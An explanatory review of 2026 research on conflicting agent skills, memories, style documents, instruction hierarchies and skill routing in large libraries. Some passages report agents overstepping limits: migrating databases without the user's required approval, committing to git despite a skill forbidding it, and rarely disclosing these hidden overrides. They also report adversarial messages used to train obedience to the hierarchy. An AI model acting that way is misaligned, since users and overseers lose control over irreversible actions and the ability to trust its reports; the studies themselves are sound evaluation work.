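The seven models ranged from Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, to Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. When a skill was loaded alone, the models followed 93–99% of its rules. Adding a skill for a different job made no difference, but adding one for the same job cut this to 61–62% for all seven models.

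The contradiction explains little of this drop. If it were the only problem, the models could still follow 11 of the 12 rules, or 92%. Compliance fell by 28 to 35 percentage points even on the five rules in each skill that the models could always follow.

Most outputs followed one skill and dropped the other. Razmara and colleagues count an output as a takeover if it follows all three exclusive rules of one skill and none of the other's. In one case, Qwen3-4B followed all six rules of the ticket-number skill but only the shared rule of the other. It left out the risk line, although nothing in the ticket-number skill conflicts with it.

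| Model | Takeovers, skills as written | Worked examples removed | Each file ends with an example that follows both skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 22% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 7% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 34% | 2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49% | 19% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 41% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | not tested | 15% |

The worked examples cause much of the problem. Each one shows a complete output that follows one skill and lacks what the other requires, and the models tend to copy it. When only one skill kept its example, that skill prevailed in 67–93% of takeovers on every model tested except Phi-4-mini, which nearly always followed whichever skill came second. An auditor who compared only the rules would miss this.

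Loading order also affects which skill prevails, and the effect varies by model. The skill listed first prevailed in 77% of GPT-4.1's takeovers but only 3% of Phi-4-mini's. How often takeovers happen also depends on the task. For daily status updates, every output from all seven models was a takeover. For SQL queries, no model's takeover rate exceeded 19%, because the two sets of rules governed different parts of the query.

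These skills are more rigid than many real ones because they consist largely of required lines in a fixed format. Razmara and colleagues also reanalysed Yan and colleagues' published runs, in which Claude Code worked with pairs of real skills. Runs that used both skills met the first skill's unique requirements about 8 percentage points less often than runs that used only that skill. This effect is much smaller, and nobody randomised which skills a run used.

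### Merging the two files

The most effective fix was to replace the two files with one. Claude Opus 5.5 read each pair, labelled the rules that interact, combined the entangled ones and copied the rest word for word. It ended each merged file with a worked example that follows both skills. With these files, all seven models followed 96–99% of the achievable rules, and 68–94% of outputs followed all ten. There were no takeovers.

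When the researchers pasted both complete skills into one file, including their original examples, takeovers still made up 34–73% of outputs. A plain list of both skills' rules, with no examples, did better. Adding Claude's example to that list raised GPT-4.1's share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 89%. The same example also removes most takeovers when the files stay separate, as the table shows.

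The example has to be correct, so the quality of the merging model matters. Mistral-7B never wrote an example that met all ten rules, and adding its examples to the list didn't help. Models that merged the files for themselves met 71–95% of the achievable rules. A developer who merges real skills would also have to check the result by hand or with an LLM judge, because real skills don't come with a program for each rule. Someone would presumably have to repeat the merge whenever either skill changed.

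### What a careful reader finds in the text

The benchmark also provides a small test of static auditing, because the interactions are known in advance. A co-author who had not written the skills or seen the labels read all 16 pairs of skills and listed every pair of rules that seemed to interact. Each pair of skills contained three interactions, for a total of 48.

| Planted interaction | Found with the right label | Found with the wrong label | Missed |
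|---|---|---|---|
| 16 contradictory | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 shared | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 entangled | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The co-author listed only pairs that the researchers had planted, so precision was 100%. Recall was 92% (44 of 48). But the co-author labelled four of the entangled pairs as contradictory. A developer using this list to find contradictions would get 20 reports, 16 of them real, and might delete a rule that only needed careful placement. In those four pairs, one rule fixed an exact position, such as the first line, and the other asked for something nearby, such as "at the top". The four missed pairs involved limits on length or format, which are easy to overlook because they don't mention the content they restrict.

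Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all 48 interactions correctly and reported no others, so it did better than the human reader on this test. The seven other models were much less reliable. GPT-4.1 labelled 39 correctly and reported 8 that did not exist, while Mistral-7B labelled 4 correctly and invented 61. The task was easier than auditing a real collection. Two six-rule skills form 36 cross-pairs, of which three interact. Interactions are probably far rarer in a large library, which would lower precision.

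Even a perfect list of interactions would not have predicted the takeovers, because compliance fell most for the exclusive rules, which nothing in the other skill conflicts with. When Razmara and colleagues removed the examples and every contradictory and entangled rule, four of the six models tested still followed all the exclusive rules of both skills 24 to 33 percentage points less often than their results with single skills would predict. A static audit can show that some output would satisfy both skills, but to learn whether a model will produce one, a developer has to run the skills separately and together and compare the outputs.

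### A written standard against existing code

A coding agent also picks up conventions from the code it reads, and these may contradict its written instructions. Such conflicts are probably common, since Cai and colleagues often found projects that didn't follow their own rules. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested which source agents follow when the two disagree. Most of the paper is about what they call coherence debt, the number of facts an edit depends on that are neither in the agent's context nor learned by the model in training. That number doesn't reflect conflicts between facts available to the agent, so they tested these in a separate experiment.

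A file called STYLE.md listed ten rules, such as handling money as whole cents, and the project's existing code broke either four or all ten of them. The agent wrote a series of new functions, receiving each task only after finishing the previous one. A program then checked whether the agent had followed the document or the code wherever the two conflicted. Across 39 trials, which covered three models in one coding agent and a second agent built on different software, the agents always followed the document.

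The agents still followed the document in trials where it required the worse practice and the code showed the better one. The researchers reversed the arrangement in some trials to rule out the possibility that the models already knew whole cents are better practice. With 39 successes in 39 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 91% to 100%.

The researchers then measured the effect of an outdated document, using ten trials per condition and 3,385 decisions in total. Agents chose the better form 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with a standard that required the worse form. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it. Correcting the file is better still, because good code alone led to the better form only a third of the time.

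It isn't clear why the document prevailed so completely. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and they did not separate the effect of the document's authority from the effects of its prose format and the order in which the agent read the material. They also discarded an earlier version of the no-standard condition because every task still told the agent to reread the missing document. If tasks in the other conditions contained the same reminder, the agents were partly obeying a direct instruction to consult the document.

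An audit limited to instruction files would miss this conflict, since STYLE.md could be internally consistent and still contradict the project's code. The auditor has to compare each rule with the code it governs.

### A stored memory against a skill

A memory can also conflict with a skill. Suppose a memory records that a user deploys software to one server, while a newer skill requires a different one. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) uses the term "epistemic parity" for conflicts like this, in which both sources are legitimate and no rule ranks them.

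Pandey wrote 52 scenarios, 13 each for conflicts over facts, output format, procedure and permission. In each scenario, a model received a memory, a skill and a vague request such as "Initiate the deployment process". A program determined which source the model had followed, usually from its tool call. Three open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) attempted every scenario three times under each of three conditions, which gave 1,383 completed runs. The table shows how often the models followed the skill, first with no stated priority and then with a system prompt directive that skills take absolute precedence over memories.

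| Conflict | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 52% → 41% | 81% → 87% | 88% → 100% |
| Format | 39% → 65% | 32% → 83% | 87% → 97% |
| Procedure | 48% → 36% | 84% → 92% | 94% → 100% |
| Permission | 77% → 92% | 97% → 97% | 28% → 90% |

Without the directive, the models did not consistently follow either source. They differed most on permission conflicts, where the skill required an action that the memory prohibited, such as migrating a database without the user's approval. Llama-3.3-70B took the prohibited action in 97% of runs, and GPT-OSS-20B did so in 28%.

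The directive worked fairly well on the two stronger models, though Llama-3.3-70B still failed to follow it in 13% of factual conflicts and 17% of format conflicts, more than the 3–10% given in the paper's abstract. But it also made GPT-OSS-20B take the prohibited action in 90% of permission conflicts. A developer might add such a directive to settle conflicts over server names and unknowingly cancel a user's ban on irreversible actions. The user would not see the directive, so it would be a hidden override.

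In the remaining condition, Pandey swapped the order of the memory and the skill. Moving the skill closer to the request made it prevail more often in factual and procedural conflicts on all three models. Pandey reports a p-value of 0.031 for these six shifts in the same direction, but that overstates the evidence because the three models worked on the same 26 scenarios, so the results aren't independent. In format conflicts, the two Llama models shifted the other way.

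The models rarely told the user about the conflict, disclosing nothing in 89% of all runs. Of the 887 runs that a tool call decided, 98.8% contained no text. A deployed agent might disclose more, because it would usually write a message after receiving the tool's result, which this single-step test did not allow. But by then it would already have deployed the software or migrated the database. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model that often stopped to ask, and it did so less often under the directive (11 of 53 text replies) than without it (31 of 79).

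Pandey wrote and reviewed the scenarios alone, and each percentage in the table comes from only 13 scenarios. Small differences between cells therefore mean little, though the change from 28% to 90% is too large to dismiss.

### Whether models obey a stated priority

Pandey's directive is a simple instruction hierarchy. Razmara and colleagues tried the same remedy, telling the models which skill takes precedence in a conflict and instructing them to follow all the other rules of both skills. Takeovers still made up 36–82% of outputs, and on GPT-4.1 they rose from 77% to 82%. Even if the models had obeyed the priority rule, it could not have helped much, because it resolves only the one pair of contradictory rules. An instruction to apply both skills worked better on the two strongest models, which then followed 88–89% of the achievable rules with almost no takeovers, though only about one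 output in five was fully correct.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave conflicting instructions to models from around 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one example, the system message required at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. The models obeyed the system message in 10–46% of cases on average, although they followed 75–91% of such requirements when given one at a time.

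Recent open-weight models still have the problem. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out that a system prompt differs from a user's message in three ways at once: it comes first, it has a special role in the chat format, and it is worded like a policy. They tested 14 models, most of them with step-by-step thinking both on and off, and varied these features separately while keeping the text of each instruction fixed.

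Putting an operator's policy in the system message gave it little protection. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, the policy prevailed less often for every model when it came first in the system message than when the same text came first in a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen models usually followed a later instruction over the operator's, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the operator when they acted at all. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also reports large differences among eight models. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user and some showed no effect of the message type.

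When two conflicting lines appeared in the same message, Laddha and colleagues found that the earlier line prevailed in 72–95% of replies that followed either. This is the opposite of OpenAI's tie-break, in which later instructions override earlier ones, and the gpt-oss models showed the same pattern as the rest. The finding also conflicts with Pandey's factual and procedural results, where being closer to the request helped. A developer therefore can't assume that putting the important rule first, or last, will settle a conflict.

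Laddha and colleagues also gave each instruction an explicit priority number and told the models that the lower number wins. Thinking helped the Qwen models, raising Qwen3.5-9B's score on this rule from 73% to 91%. But the data ruled out 95% reliability for every model, even with only two priority levels. More levels make the task harder. According to Pandey, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on ManyIH-Bench, which uses up to 12 levels, with 43% accuracy. GPT-5.4 reached 40%, despite scoring above 99% on tests with two levels.

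Some of these failures occur after the model has chosen the right instruction. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide the process into identifying the relevant instructions, deciding which has priority and producing a response that complies. They found that the stage at which models fail most varies with the model, the task and the length of the context. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies the same division to cases where the system and the user request different tasks. Before special training, six models produced exactly what the system message required in 10–55% of cases. When Qwen3.5-9B's response matched neither task, 81% of the failures were at the last stage, after the model had recognised both tasks and picked the right one.

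Training can make a model considerably better at obeying higher-priority instructions. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a program can grade, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Another model kept writing new lower-priority messages to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-priority rule, and GPT-5-Mini earned a reward for keeping to the rule.

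| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of obedience to the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Attacks by people who adapted to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Chat responses preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

This is good evidence that the weakness is not permanent, although the handling of conflicts between the system and the developer did not improve and chat quality fell slightly. The published tests also leave out the strongest models of October 2026. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 merged the clashing skills almost perfectly, but Razmara and colleagues did not test whether it would follow both files if they were left unmerged.

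A model that obeyed ranks better would still have no ranking between two skills in the same message. In Guo and colleagues' definition of the hierarchy, B is the set of responses that the higher-ranking roles allow, and C is the set that satisfies the instructions of the next role down. The model must choose from B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and otherwise choose from B and ignore the lower role's conflicting instructions. If the developer's message contains both commit-message skills, no response can satisfy all 12 rules, so C is empty and cannot overlap with B. Taken literally, the definition then requires the model to disregard the developer's whole message, including the ten rules it could have followed. Guo and colleagues presumably don't intend this, but their training tasks put the conflicting instructions in lower-ranking roles, so the tasks provide no evidence about how the trained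 model would handle clashing skills of equal rank.

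## Breaking a skill collection one defect at a time

Razmara and colleagues loaded both skills into the prompt, so their models never had to choose between them. A deployed agent usually chooses a skill from its name and description before reading the rest, and other skills in the collection can lead it to choose the wrong one. In *SkillSeam*, Kang (2026) started with an orderly collection of 16 skills, added six defects one after another, and measured how each one affected an agent's work. Several of the defects concern relations among skills, so a reviewer who read each file on its own could miss them.

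### Six defects in six steps

Each version of the collection adds one defect to the version before it and is otherwise byte-for-byte identical. An agent attempted the same 32 tasks with each version. Each was an ordinary request for which one skill was clearly right.

Kang argues that an audit should measure each defect where its effect ought to appear first. For example, moving rarely needed reference material into the main skill files makes the agent load more text on every task, but it may still complete all of them.

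| Defect added | Where it should show | Effect | Tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference material moved into the skill files | Skill text loaded per task | 357 → 570 tokens | 28 of 31 → 31 of 32 |
| A reference whose target is unreachable | Total tokens per task | 13,052 → 21,400 | 31 → 30 of 32 |
| A duplicate skill under another name | Skill chosen | Separate test | 30 → 30 of 32 |
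| No boundary between two skills | Conflicting ownership | Separate test | 30 → 30 of 32 |
| Vague descriptions | Routing conflicts | 3 → 30 of 32 tasks | 30 → 29 of 32 |
| One small skill merged, one large skill split | Tasks completed | As in the next column | 29 → 25 of 32 |

The number of completed tasks barely changed until the last step, when it fell by four, and even that drop could be chance. Kang compares versions with McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks whose outcome changed. If a defect had no effect, each of those tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction. The evidence for an effect is strongest if only four outcomes changed, all from success to failure, but a split that one-sided would still occur by chance 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time.

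The defects accumulate, so their individual effects are hard to separate. When Kang made the descriptions vague, the collection already contained an unreachable reference, a duplicate and two skills with no boundary between them. Adding each defect separately to the orderly collection would have isolated its effect. All six steps used one model, one random seed and one starting collection. Kang worked alone and wrote the guide whose six principles the defects violate, so the results need independent support.

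### A duplicate skill under another name

The duplicate and the missing boundary did not change the number of completed tasks. A first test, with 30 sessions per condition, also detected no effect on routing. Kang then wrote separate tests designed to make the two defects cause failures. The results show what the defects can do, but they are weak evidence of how often the defects cause failures in ordinary use.

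In the test of duplicates, the agent always had two skills. One was expense-core, which handles personal expenses. The other was an unrelated skill in the control condition, and in the defective condition it was expense-alias, which covers the same work as expense-core in synonymous terms. Kang gave the unrelated skill exactly as many characters as the alias, so extra files or text could not explain a difference between the conditions.

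The 32 requests formed 16 pairs, and the two requests in each pair asked for the same thing in different words. In Kang's English rendering, one request was to "record one personal expense" and its partner was to "log one personal purchase". In the control condition, the agent opened expense-core for both. In the defective condition, it still opened expense-core for the "record" request, but for the "log" request it opened expense-alias first and then expense-core.

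The alias was a workable substitute in this test, so opening it would not necessarily make the task fail. The danger, which Mason also saw in repeated rules, is that someone will later edit only one copy. If a company added a rule to expense-core requiring receipts for large purchases, the rule might apply to employees who "record" expenses but not to those who "log" them.

Of the 32 requests, 15 went to the duplicate, compared with none in the control condition. Wording changed which skill the request went to in 8 of the 16 pairs, and the agent read both skills in 12 sessions. The problem affected all four operations Kang tested, least often for adding up expenses (2 of 8 requests) and most often for setting a budget (6 of 8). By McNemar's test, 15 changes in the same direction would occur by chance about 0.006% of the time. That calculation treats the requests as independent, although they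 are variations on four operations, so it overstates the evidence.

The published counts also disagree slightly. A pair whose route changes sends one request to the duplicate, and any other pair sends none or two, so eight changed pairs should give an even total. Kang reports an entropy of 0.989 bits for the agent's first choices, a measure of how evenly they were split, which fits 14 requests better than 15. Perhaps Kang defined a wrong route a little more broadly than a wrong first choice, but a difference of one request doesn't affect the conclusion.

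### Two skills that claim the same job

Kang's test of ownership used two skills, report-lane and currency-lane. In the control condition, the first was responsible for exporting expense reports and the second for converting currencies. In the defective condition, both skills claimed both jobs. Before doing any work, the model had to inspect the skills and state whether their ownership claims conflicted. It reported a conflict in 14 of 16 sessions when the claims overlapped and in none of 16 when they didn't.

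This tests whether a model can recognise a conflict when asked, as the detection task in *ConInstruct* does. The model did well, with a recall of 88% and no false alarms. But it opened the wrong skill first in 8 of the 16 sessions with overlapping claims. Random choice would give the same rate, and the files contained little reason to prefer either skill.

Overlap mattered much less when the agent carried out ordinary tasks. In a separate set of 32, 3 went to the wrong skill, compared with none when the skills had separate jobs, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The skills' names may have helped, since a request to export a report still resembled "report-lane" whatever was written in the files. Kang warns against reading the 14 of 16 as a failure rate for users' tasks.

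### Descriptions that could fit anything

A good trigger lets the model decide from the user's request whether the skill applies. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) contrasts the description "Handles releases" with one that says the skill drafts release notes from the changes merged between two versions and should be used when updating a changelog. A relevant request would probably share words with the second description.

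Kang replaced triggers of the second kind with bland labels such as "helps with scheduling". Routing conflicts rose from 3 of 32 tasks to 30 of 32. The agent loaded an average of 2,061 tokens of skill text, up from 552, which suggests that it opened several skills before settling on one. Accuracy fell by only 3.1 percentage points, or one task, so a developer who tested only whether tasks succeeded would have seen almost no difference.

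Other evidence suggests that vague descriptions can do more harm than this. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) used a search engine, rather than an agent, to search 20,000 public skills by their descriptions. The intended skill came first in 88.5% of cases when its description was sound and 82.6% when it was defective. *SkillChain* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a deployed Alibaba shopping assistant that answers requests about photos. Most of its routing failures came from descriptions that did not clearly include or exclude the request. After the team revised the descriptions, merging or removing skills where necessary, routing F1 rose from 65.5 to 78.0.

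Hu and colleagues also found that a wrongly chosen skill can be worse than none. An LLM judge rated how sensible the assistant's tool calls were, from 0 to 100. The score was 54.4 without skills, 46.7 with the first set of automatically written skills, and 55.3 once the descriptions had improved. Hu and colleagues explain that an assistant without a skill might overlook the best tool, but one with the wrong skill is told to call an unsuitable tool. Kang's agent probably avoided this problem because it could recover by opening another skill.

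### Requests that should not activate the skill

Tests of ordinary tasks can miss routing defects because each task has one obvious skill and a good model may work around a bad choice. *SkillSpec* (2026), from which Kang took the idea of giving every skill its own check, warns that a capable agent may mask a skill's defects by compensating for them. In Kang's larger comparison, accuracy with 16 skills was 91.8% for the organised collection and 91.0% for the disorganised one. The small difference could mean that the tests missed routing defects, or that organisation doesn't matter much for these tasks. Only a test that records which skill the agent opened can distinguish these explanations.

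Kang's full suite of 100 tasks therefore includes several kinds of request. The table gives an invented example of each, for a skill that records expenses.

| Kind of request | Example | Defect it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Record a €12 taxi fare | The skill fails at its own job |
| Paraphrase | Log €12 for a cab | A duplicate attracts some wordings |
| Near miss | Record when the taxi arrived | The description is too broad |
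| Ambiguous | Export my expenses in dollars | Two skills claim the same work |
| Out of domain | Write a birthday poem | The agent opens a skill when none applies |

A skill whose description told the agent to use it for everything would get a perfect score on a test set with only the first two kinds of request. Only near misses and out-of-domain requests can show unintended scope.

An evaluator can also keep the request fixed and add tempting skills. *SkillRouter* (2026) had a language model write three kinds of plausible but incorrect skills: some from the same field that solve another problem, some that use the same technology for another purpose, and some that are more general but lack the specific ability needed. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) grouped skills with similar descriptions but different operations, such as adding numbers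 and averaging them. With ten skills and two such competitors for each, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Both models are old, but a wrong choice here would produce a wrong answer, whereas choosing Kang's duplicate did not.

The scoring has to reward an agent for opening no skills when the task requires none. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares S, the set of skills the agent selected, with G, the set the task requires. If the task requires any skills, the score is 2|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|). An agent that opens the one required skill and one distractor gets 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 67%. If the task requires none, the agent gets full marks for opening none and zero otherwise.

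### Checking the trigger phrases themselves

Kang's tests require someone to write requests and run an agent. A static check of the description takes less work. *SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) presents a tool that diagnoses and rewrites skills, and one of its checks compares phrases that should activate a skill with phrases that should not. For a spreadsheet skill, the first group includes "create a new spreadsheet from scratch", and the second includes a warning not to activate the skill for chart images without spreadsheets.

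The tool turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It blends in the surrounding sentence, because a word like "spreadsheet" can appear in both groups. The distance between two phrases is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so phrases that point in the same direction have a distance of zero. The tool then calculates three measures:

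- Coverage breadth is the average distance between activating phrases. A low value suggests that the skill may activate for too few of its intended tasks.
- Negative specificity is the distance from each excluding phrase to the nearest activating phrase, averaged over all the excluding phrases.
- Boundary sharpness is the smallest of those distances.

Suppose a description has three exclusions, at distances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.06 from their nearest activating phrases. Its negative specificity is 0.27, but its boundary sharpness is only 0.06, because the third exclusion closely resembles something the skill should handle. An author could reword that exclusion or narrow the activating phrase nearest to it.

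Gautam and colleagues found that human authors almost never state exclusions. The 186 human-written skills averaged 0.006 on both measures of separation, specificity and sharpness, while skills rewritten by the tool averaged 0.338 and 0.238 respectively. This improvement is nearly automatic because the tool adds exclusions, and a description without them scores zero on both measures.

Gautam and colleagues also compared descriptions with actual task instructions. The rewritten descriptions were closest to their own task in 17 of 23 cases, compared with 13 of 23 for the human-written ones. But the tool had used each skill's task when rewriting its description, so the new descriptions may have scored better because they reuse the task's vocabulary. No agent had to choose a skill in this comparison either. *Signals and Queries* (2026) argues that similarity to a description cannot represent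 the near misses that separate a skill from its closest neighbour, which are what a trigger check most needs to catch.

When an Excel assistant chose for itself whether to open a skill, it opened one on 36% of requests with the tool's library of 22 skills and on 20% with an unimproved library of 69. It passed 26 of 50 tasks with each library. Gautam and colleagues treat the higher rate as a sign that the assistant recognises the skills more easily, but they don't report how many of the extra activations were appropriate.

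It is also unclear whether written exclusions help an agent. Kang added "not for" labels to a disorganised collection, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.7% on about 100 tasks. The drop could be chance, but the result doesn't support the practice. Kang attributes the drop to the labels describing a boundary without making the triggering condition easier to observe.

SkillAxe evaluates skills one at a time, so two duplicates with clear boundaries would both pass. Its trigger check also assumes that the description is accurate. *Skill++* (2026) audited 85 skills that a router had selected and found 18 whose descriptions misstated their contents, all by overstating them. One charting skill's description mentioned animation, which its instructions never covered. An auditor therefore has to compare each description with the skill's body and with the descriptions of neighbouring skills.

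### Wrong activations in independent experiments

*One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest independent evidence on duplicates. It reconstructs which skills Claude Code would load in 20,947 public repositories. An estimated 23.5% of installed skills did the same job as another skill installed alongside them. In projects that had copied a whole collection of skills, the figure was 37%.

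They then ran 312 pairs of real skills on three Claude models, first with only the installed skill and then with a similar one added. The similar skill reduced use of the installed skill by 19.9 percentage points, while task completion did not fall. Kang reported the same pattern, but this sample was much larger and used skills that other people wrote. About three-fifths of the reduction came from runs that used only the similar skill, and most of the rest came from runs that used neither.

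The agent can complete the user's task and still violate requirements in the installed skill. Yan and colleagues found that compliance with requirements that appeared only in that skill fell by 5.6 points. In one run, the project's skill prohibited any change to the state of git, the version-control system, but the agent followed a similar skill and committed the work. A similar skill replaced the installed one in 113 runs, and the final reply named the skill used in only one of them, so the replacement was usually a hidden override.

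A hook can prevent this if the developer knows which skill should take priority. When Yan and colleagues blocked the agent's first attempt to read the similar skill and directed it to the installed one, it switched in 96% of 179 cases. Compliance with the installed skill's requirements then returned to the level of runs where the agent had opened that skill first.

Unrelated skills caused far less trouble. Agents used an unrelated skill in 3.0% of Yan and colleagues' runs, and almost never in place of the right one. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found that agents loaded an irrelevant skill in 2.3% of evaluations, although failure to load any skill became common as the library grew. An auditor with limited time should therefore probably write more near misses than out-of-domain requests.

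Every task in both of those studies had a relevant skill, as did all 177 tasks that Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave to eight models in *Skill-Use*. So none of the three studies measured how often an agent opens a skill when none applies. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) found that models were generally no more likely to load a skill for a task they could not solve alone than for one they could.

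*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger planned test, with 20,400 trials of two models in four coding agents, but has not yet reported results. Some trials will remove the relevant skill and tell the agent that it must use available skills, to see whether it opens an irrelevant one. Others will test whether merely having a skill for running tests or updating documentation leads an agent to do those things when the user hasn't asked.

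## Adding a thousand irrelevant skills to an agent's library

Duplicates and vague triggers can make an agent open the wrong skill. An agent can also open no skill, and then a correct, installed instruction never reaches the model. *Lost in Implicit Routing* measured how often this happens as a library grows. The researchers kept each task and its relevant skills fixed and added up to 10,000 skills chosen without regard to the task.

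The tasks come from *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark in which each task has a written request, a folder of files, one or more relevant skills and a program that checks the result. The researchers excluded five tasks that did not run reliably, leaving 82. Of these, 26 have one relevant skill and the others have two to seven. The added skills were a random sample from more than 20,000 on a public marketplace. None had the same identifier as a relevant skill, although a few did similar work (for example, pdf-reader and pdf).

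Three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, attempted every task three times in each condition. The agent saw the name and description of every installed skill and chose which ones to open as it worked. According to its prompt, it "MUST check if any skill matches the task" before running commands. The researchers considered it infeasible to show the agent every name and description with 10,000 added skills, so they used that number only to test remedies.

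### How often the agents opened the relevant skills

Let G be the set of relevant skills and L the set the agent opens. Loaded-skill recall is |G ∩ L| / |G|, the share of relevant skills that the agent opens. The zero-load rate is the share of runs in which the agent opens nothing. Suppose the task is to copy a table from a PDF into a spreadsheet, and the relevant skills are pdf and xlsx. Four runs might go as follows.

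| Run | Skills opened | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pdf and xlsx | 100% |
| 2 | pdf | 50% |
| 3 | None | 0% |
| 4 | An unrelated charting skill | 0% |

Average recall is 37.5%. The zero-load rate is 25%, because only run 3 opened nothing.

The next table combines the results for the three open-weight models. The last column comes from a separate test in which the same models saw the same list and chose up to five useful skills, without doing the task.

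| Skills added | Loaded-skill recall | Zero-load rate | Tasks solved | Recall when only choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% | 91.5% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% | 73.9% |

With 1,000 skills added, the agents opened no skills in more than half of their runs. Even at this library size, they opened a skill outside the relevant set in only 7.2% of runs, and in about half of those, they opened one closely related to a skill they had missed. Recall also fell on tasks with a single relevant skill, from 91.9% to 38.0%.

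Task success fell much less, from 51.6% to 38.6%. With 100 skills added, it had hardly changed, although recall had already dropped by 20 points. As with Kang's vague descriptions, measuring only task success would have missed most of the problem.

However, the measure of task success is lenient because it counts a task as solved if at least one of a model's three runs passes, whereas recall averages over all the runs. The models also solved about 29% of the tasks with skills disabled, so the relevant skills added about 22 percentage points. Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills removed 13 of those points, or 58% of the benefit, which is close to the 63% fall in recall over the same range.

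The three proprietary models attempted 37 of the tasks, which the researchers treat as a consistency check.

| Model | Recall, 0 → 1,000 additions | Tasks solved, 0 → 1,000 additions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.3% → 30.9% | 64.9% → 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% → 43.0% | 59.5% → 51.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2% → 49.3% | 54.1% → 43.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a capable model working around missing instructions. It solved nearly as many tasks while opening fewer than half as many of the relevant skills. That is fine if a skill only offers advice on doing the job, but a problem if it also contains a rule that the checking program doesn't test.

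### Variation between models and coding agents

These rates don't transfer directly to other products. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), agents had 83 skills available while checking blockchain programs for flaws. GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working in the same coding agent with the same skills, opened none.

How often a model opens the relevant skill also depends on the software around it. Han and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 32% of tasks in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. The choice of tasks can make a similar difference. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 opened the relevant skill on 97% of Han and colleagues' tasks, but it opened at least one of the supplied skills in only 68% of the trials reported in *SkillsBench*. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's published loading rate applies to their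 own library.

Larger skill libraries also hurt performance in other experiments, though the size of the effect is uncertain. When Zhu and colleagues added distracting skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for selecting skills fell from 98 to 78. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of skill evaluations, discusses an experiment in which expanding the library to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 percentage points. That experiment included only task and model combinations in which every skill had already helped. The review notes that the same runs may have been used both to select these combinations and to measure the drop. If so, chance may have inflated the starting pass rate, which could account for some of the drop.

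### Why the agents stopped opening skills

The models could still recognise most of the relevant skills. With 1,000 irrelevant skills added, GLM-5 chose 82.5% of the relevant ones when it only had to choose, but opened 20.9% of them while working. The additions did make recognition harder, as recall fell by about 25 points in the choosing test, but recall during the work fell by 46 points. The comparison isn't quite even, because opening a skill takes a step and naming one doesn't.

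The length of the list alone might make the relevant entries hard to find. To test this, the researchers kept all 1,000 added entries but replaced their text with placeholders of about the same length, leaving the relevant skills readable. They did this on ten tasks, with three runs per model, and then replaced one field at a time, with a single run per model.

| What the agent saw on the ten tasks | Loaded-skill recall | Zero-load rate |
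|---|---|---|
| No added skills | 73.5% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 additions, readable | 18.6% | 62.2% |
| 1,000 additions, all fields replaced | 63.9% | 23.6% |
| 1,000 additions, descriptions replaced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| 1,000 additions, names replaced | 43.7% | 40.0% |

Recall mostly recovered even though the list stayed long, and replacing only the descriptions worked about as well as replacing everything. The researchers conclude that the descriptions cause most of the problem. They suggest that a working agent treats each description as a conditional instruction ("open this skill if this situation arises") and has to monitor a thousand of them while doing the task. This is their interpretation of the agents' behaviour, as they did not examine the models' internal processing.

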